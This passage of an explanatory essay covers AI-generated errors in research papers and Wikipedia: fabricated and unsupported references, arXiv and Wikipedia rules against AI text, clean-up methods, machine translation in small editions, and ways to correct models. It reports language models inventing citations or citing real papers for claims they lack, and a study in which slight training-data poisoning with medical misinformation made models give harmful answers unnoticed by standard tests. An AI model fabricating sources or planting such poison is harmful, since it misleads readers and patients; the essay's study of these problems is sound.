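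The high threshold protects authors from false alarms, but it requires a moderator to confirm each case. Integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could police the rule at scale. Most offenders have only one or two invented references in an otherwise normal list, which also makes the rule harder to enforce. Both large audits used data from before the ban, so they cannot show whether it works.

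On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they had generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Fewer papers would give moderators more time for each, but the cap does not directly address invented references.

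The limit may not reduce the number of papers much either. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

### Real works that do not support the claim

All these checks test whether a cited work exists. A model can also cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't contain, and that reference will pass. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real works are the "bigger and more important problem", and Zhao and colleagues think they are more common than invented references. People made this mistake long before AI, so a count of these citations would again need a baseline.

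Some references fall between the two problems because they identify a real paper but describe it wrongly. In the test of 26 models, 7,581 answers gave a real title and an identifier that led to the right paper. The journal and year were nearly always correct, but only about half of the answers listed the right authors. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and made up the rest. Software can easily correct these references by copying the whole record from an index.

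Looking up a paper does not show whether it supports a claim. Someone has to read the relevant part and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Tay notes that automatic methods for making this comparison are not foolproof. Even the academic search tools that almost never invent a reference sometimes cite real papers for claims those papers do not support.

Pressure to avoid invented references may also increase unsupported claims, and vice versa. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic documents under different instructions. Documents written under strict citation demands had more invalid references, while those written under freer instructions more often contained claims with no support. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to treat a fall in invented references as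 proof that the claims in AI-assisted papers have become more reliable.

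## AI-generated errors in encyclopaedias and in language models

Anyone who finds an error on Wikipedia can correct it without waiting for the author or a publisher. The site keeps every version of every article, so editors can see who added a sentence and when. If AI-written text has replaced a sound paragraph, they can restore the old one, much as a laboratory can thaw a vial from before a contamination. But if a chatbot wrote the first version, editors have no earlier version to restore, as with a cell line that a contaminant took over while its founder was still establishing it.

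Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and AI makes errors harder to notice. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the longtime editor Sage Ross explains that editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject. Chatbots can now produce writing that meets both criteria.

### How editors find AI-written text

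Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair such text. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* and a report by 林 on the Taiwanese site yam News describe roughly this procedure:

1. Search Wikipedia for wording that chatbots overuse, such as "stands as a testament", preferably several phrases at once.
2. Use the page history to find the edit that added the text. If it dates from before 2023, AI almost certainly did not write it.
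3. Look at the same person's other recent edits.
4. Open the cited sources and check that they support the text.
5. Remove or rewrite what fails, and nominate the article for deletion if little is left.

The guide warns that the second step rules out AI "startlingly often". This is not so surprising, because language models learned some of their habits from the writing of Wikipedia's editors. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* adds that editors should look for a combination of signs rather than rely on one.

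Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing asks editors not to clean up only the surface signs, such as stray boldface and broken formatting, because the unsupported claims would remain and become harder to find.

Editors who suspect a page contains AI text but cannot deal with it themselves can add a warning banner. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 of these banners, placed on 11,780 pages from October 2024 to September 2026. The rate rose from about 190 a month before December 2025 to about 920 a month afterwards.

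Three editors placed about 70 percent of the tags, so the total depends heavily on how much time a few people had, as the lists of false cell lines once depended on Nelson-Rees's laboratory. The increase in tags therefore isn't good evidence that AI text became five times as common. But the work has been spreading to more people. The most active editor's share fell from 53 percent in June 2026 to 25 percent in September, while the number of people placing tags rose from 128 to 163.

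The tags have also become less informative. Around half came with a reason, and at first most reasons cited something in the text. By September more than 80 percent cited an outside authority instead, usually the clean-up project's noticeboard. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 contained nothing else. The next editor can follow a link to a useful discussion of everything one person added, but can't tell from it which sentence to check.

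Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were right. The clean-up guide cites research in which heavy users of language models recognised AI text about 90 percent of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That is correct only if about half of the pages the expert checks are AI-written. If only 5 percent are, an expert who is right about 90 percent of both AI and human pages would tag 45 of the 50 AI pages in every 1,000 and 95 of the 950 human ones, so about two thirds of the tags would be wrong. Editors probably do better than this because they don't choose pages at random, but the guide's figure understates the share of false tags for anyone who patrols ordinary articles.

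### Real sources that do not support the text

The project's example of a bad article is about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*. According to 林, the AI-written passages cited real but off-topic German and French publications, and the French one was about a different organism.

The usual fault in AI-generated encyclopaedia articles seems to be a plausible sentence that cites a real, relevant source that does not contain the information. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a large check by Wiki Education, which helps university classes write for Wikipedia. It ran the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 178 (5.8 percent), none of them from before ChatGPT's release. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification in this way, while only about 7 percent had invented sources. About half the staff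 spent a month on the review.

Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told Wiki Education that flagged text in student work has always contained something that failed verification. Neither he nor the staff seem to have checked unflagged articles as closely, and people also attach the wrong source to a claim, so it is hard to say how much worse the AI text was. The finding still matters for choosing a remedy, because software that only checks whether a source exists would have passed most of these articles.

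### From quick deletion to a ban

Someone who wants to delete a Wikipedia article normally has to start a discussion that lasts seven days. In August 2025, English Wikipedia gave administrators the power to delete some AI-written pages at once. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the change, which was that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them.

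The rule covers pages that nobody reviewed before posting. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists three signs that count as evidence of this:

- text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!"
- nonsensical citations, for instance with the wrong authors
- references that do not exist, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or a book number that fails its built-in check

A high score from an AI detector does not count under the rule. This protects people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's, but the rule also misses articles with real references, like the one on the beetle.

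On 24 November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using language models to create articles "from scratch" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It did not mention adding AI text to existing articles. By early 2026, reports about AI were overwhelming the editors who handle complaints, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March, editors accepted a broader rule. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits that count.

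Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided the model adds no content, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules. Under the guideline, writing style alone is not enough evidence to punish anyone.

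Other Wikipedia editions set their own rules. The heise online article *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two thirds of voters on German Wikipedia approved a ban in February 2026. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May.

Since autumn 2026, Wikipedia's editing page has also warned people before they save if they paste text that still carries a chatbot's hidden formatting data. The warning became the default on English Wikipedia on 24 September and on the other editions on 8 October. A determined person can avoid it by stripping out the hidden data, but many people who break the rule presumably just don't know it exists.

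A ban also helps editors clean up articles. Before March 2026, an editor who found AI-generated paragraphs in an existing article had to show what was wrong with them. Now an editor can remove them without disproving each sentence, if it is clear that a model wrote them.

### How much AI text there is, and how long it stays

The best-known estimate comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which set two detectors to wrongly flag 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5 and then applied them to new ones. They flagged over 5 percent of new articles in English and fewer in German, French and Italian. Since about 1 percent would be false alarms, the evidence supports a minimum of roughly 4 percent for English. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimated an effect of about 1 percent in certain categories, but it looked at the influence of language models on articles in general,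 most of which are older than ChatGPT.

Some of the flagged articles were harmless and others were propaganda. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's newspaper, reproduces an account of a user who created three AI-written articles in one day. The user also changed the outcome given in an article on a war in Dibra, in the Balkans, from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and an hour later started an article on an uprising there. Moderators have since deleted that article.

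AI text is now far more common on the web as a whole than on Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one crawlable page in four contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Pages tagged for AI text make up less than 0.2 percent of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles, but that figure includes only the pages editors have noticed and tagged.

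Some AI-generated text clearly stays for years. The clean-up guide tells editors that passages which overuse "delve" probably date from 2023 or early 2024, which would be useless advice if editors had already removed them all. It also describes people repeatedly fixing false details in someone else's AI text without realising where the mistakes came from. Page histories record when each passage was added and removed, so researchers could measure directly how long such text stays, at least where somebody eventually identified it as AI-generated.

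AI-generated text can also reach Wikipedia through the sources it cites. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites written largely by AI. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them. Some of these references may have been added before the site in question began using AI. Next and Wikimédia France have since announced a moderation tool aimed at such sites, and Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) presents it.

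*Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) mentions cases from before 2009 in which newspapers copied fabrications from Wikipedia and Wikipedia editors then cited the newspapers as proof. A website that a language model writes from Wikipedia can now repeat a fabrication and be cited as proof in the same way, with no journalist involved.

Still, open editing has advantages. Grokipedia, launched by xAI in October 2025, is an encyclopaedia that a language model drafts and maintains. Readers can only suggest corrections, and DiResta and Robertson found that the site had stopped reviewing edits (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026).

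### Scots, Greenlandic and other small editions

Wikipedia had many bad articles before chatbots. In August 2020 a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles in the Scots edition, roughly a third of the total. Most were English sentences with some words and spellings changed. The teenager had started at age 12 and meant well.

Cleaning up was fairly straightforward once people knew about the problem. The articles came from one account, so its edit history listed them all. Scots also has many speakers, some of whom organised sessions to rewrite articles, and editors deleted thousands of others. But the problem had taken about seven years to attract wide attention, although any fluent reader could have recognised it immediately.

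Greenlandic has only about 57,000 speakers. In September 2025, the journalist Jacob Judah described the history of its Wikipedia edition in *MIT Technology Review*. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the edition about four years earlier, it had around 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak the language. Translation software had produced many of the newer ones, and one gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted almost everything, but Greenlandic speakers did not come forward to write replacements, and he eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition. The committee responsible for language editions agreed in 2025, noting that AI tools had often produced nonsense.

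There was a good reason for the drastic step of closing the encyclopaedia. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so translation models learn from it. If its articles are bad machine translations, the next model learns the mistakes, and people paste that model's output into Wikipedia again. Judah calls this a doom spiral. Nobody has measured how much worse it made translation into Greenlandic, but the mechanism is the same as in the protein databases, where software copied labels that software had written.

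Other editions also depend heavily on automation. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that software generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), an audit of 106 Swahili articles found that 44 (41.5 percent) had come through Wikipedia's translation tool or mainly from bots, compared with 7 percent or less in most European editions.

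These percentages do not measure errors. A bot that turns census tables into short articles may be very accurate, and a fluent editor may have corrected every sentence the translation tool produced. An edition needs enough people who can judge the text. Any edition can adopt English Wikipedia's rule that translators must know both languages, but enforcing it takes a second person who knows them too.

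### Searching for contradictions

Language models can also help find errors, including human ones. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, a system that looks for statements in English Wikipedia that contradict each other. It takes one fact, searches the encyclopaedia for related passages, and uses a language model to check whether any of them conflict with the fact. The model can search again, for example to find out whether a name in two passages refers to the same person. It finally gives a score between 0 and 1.

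One article, for instance, said that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received a dukedom in 1515, but a table elsewhere gave 1492 as the start of his dukedom.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the 1 November 2024 version of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these as contradictions, or 3.3 percent of the sample. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. CLAIRE must also have missed some contradictions.

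When two statements conflict, often only one is wrong, which would put the share of false statements found this way nearer 1.6 percent. But this method misses false statements that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, more than half concerned numbers, and 23 percent involved numbers that differed by one, such as consecutive years.

People would still have to do a lot of checking. Almost half of the 44 flags were false alarms, often because the system had confused two things with the same name or compared figures from different years. Semnani and colleagues' estimate implies that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts. If CLAIRE flagged 6.3 percent of them and each flag took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 12 million hours. Editors would have to restrict the search to important articles or high scores.

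CLAIRE's scores are only moderately reliable. On a test set of 478 facts, CLAIRE classified 69.3 percent correctly, while labelling every fact consistent would have been correct for 59 percent. The test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

In a trial, eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another article with any other tools. They found 64.7 percent more contradictions with CLAIRE. The benefit may be smaller on an ordinary page, because the researchers used articles they knew to contain several contradictions. It still makes sense to have CLAIRE search and editors judge, because people are good at judging a contradiction but slow to find the conflicting page.

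Comparing AI-written articles with their sources is more useful than comparing them with one another, because an invented detail about an obscure beetle, for example, probably contradicts nothing else in the encyclopaedia. One volunteer has built an AI tool that checks whether a citation supports the sentence it follows, but Ilyas Lebleu, a cofounder of the clean-up project, says the tool still makes mistakes.

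Contradictions had also spread to datasets that researchers use to test language models. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking software, 7.3 percent of the claims marked as supported conflicted with another part of Wikipedia. Correcting a Wikipedia article would not change the copy in the dataset.

### The path of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a common way of photographing very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but by April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

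Retraction Watch described a likely origin of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" that February. A 1959 article on bacteria has "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" beside it in the next, and the software that turned the scanned page into text apparently read across both columns. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology, led by Aaron Snoswell, added a second explanation in *The Conversation*. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, before chatbots were in general use.

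The two explanations are compatible. A translation error better explains the Iranian papers, and the scanning error explains how the phrase could have entered the training text of language models. To test this, Snoswell's team gave models passages from the old bacteriology literature to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team thought the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, but could not confirm this because the companies do not publish their training data.

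A model that completes a passage this way has stored the phrase, but this doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular paper. Some authors may have mistranslated a word or copied the phrase from an earlier paper. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its journals and later issued a correction.

The phrase did little harm, since a specialist can see what the author meant. Like the misspelling "Putaitve" in the protein databases, it is useful for tracing how errors spread because it is so distinctive. A wrong dose or tissue of origin could spread the same way without being traceable by a simple search.

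### Retracted papers and false cell lines in chatbot answers

Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested in 2025 whether ChatGPT takes account of retractions. They chose 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, and asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant problem, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The team then asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from the papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive.

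The model was small and had no web access, so the test shows what it had learned, not what a current chatbot would find in a search. Some of the 61 claims may have been true, because a journal can retract a paper for reasons unrelated to its conclusions. The missing warnings are better evidence and are consistent with the lack of retraction notices in the training collection peS2o.

Search alone did not solve the problem. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 on a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The magazine then put questions about the same 21 papers to four research tools that search the literature. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions.

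Consensus later added better retraction data, and it cited only five retracted papers in a repeat of the test. This is one small comparison, but it is encouraging because the company did not have to change what its language model had learned.

Researchers could test chatbots on false cell lines in a similar way. The wording of the questions would matter a great deal, because a model may answer correctly when someone asks whether L-02 is really HeLa, and still suggest L-02 to someone who asks for a normal liver line. Only the second question resembles what a careless user would type. The literature is a poor source for models to learn from, as the papers on KB showed, but models also learn from Cellosaurus and from articles about contamination, so they might do better than the average author. The test should include obscure lines as well as famous ones, since famous errors attract far more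 warnings.

### What retraining, retrieval and editing can correct

Each text used to train a language model slightly changes billions of numbers, called weights, and later texts change the same weights again. Information about a cell line is therefore spread across many weights that the model also uses for other things, rather than kept in documents that someone could find and delete. If a publisher removes a paper from its website, the weights of a model already trained on that paper do not change.

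Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing just 0.001 percent of a training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to give harmful answers. The models did as well as before on standard medical tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The misinformation was deliberate, and honest errors may be less concentrated, but the result is a reason not to assume that accurate text will outweigh the errors.

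The most thorough method is for developers to correct the training data and train again. Companies replace their models often enough that a correction need not wait many years, but retraining is far too expensive to do for one fact. It also works only if the error is gone from the other texts that repeat it. A developer can match DOIs against a list of retracted papers, but this would miss the review articles and health advice that repeated Matsuyama's omega-3 result without citing the trial. Older models that people have downloaded cannot be recalled, just as a cell bank cannot recall a vial it has sent out.

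Retrieval, in which the model searches for documents and uses them to answer, is much faster. Ross notes that chatbots now take up new Wikipedia edits quickly. An editor who corrects an article may therefore soon correct many answers. The same speed attracts people who want to promote something, and they have begun to target even obscure articles. Retrieval also helps only if the model searches and the document it finds carries a warning about the error, which many copies of retracted papers lack.

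Model editing changes selected weights to replace one stored fact with another. Early tests reported success rates of around 96 percent, but in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) found only 38.5 percent under more realistic conditions. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer as it wrote, so one wrong word could not lead to another. When the team made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth. That would be too few edits to make one for each of the 608 lines in ICLAC's register and a few hundred retracted papers.

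"Unlearning" methods try to remove information from a model instead of replacing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several in 2025, mainly on news articles and books. When the methods were designed to preserve a model's other abilities, 21 percent of the information they were meant to remove remained. That figure rose to 83 percent after the team compressed the models, a routine step that stores each weight less precisely. The methods had evidently hidden the information with small changes to the weights, which the rounding then erased.

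Another option is to check a model's answers without changing the model. Alber's team compared medical statements in the answers with a curated database of known relationships and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. Similarly, software could look up every cell line name in Cellosaurus and attach any warning before the user sees the answer. This would work on any model, including an old one, but only for lines that have already been tested and listed.
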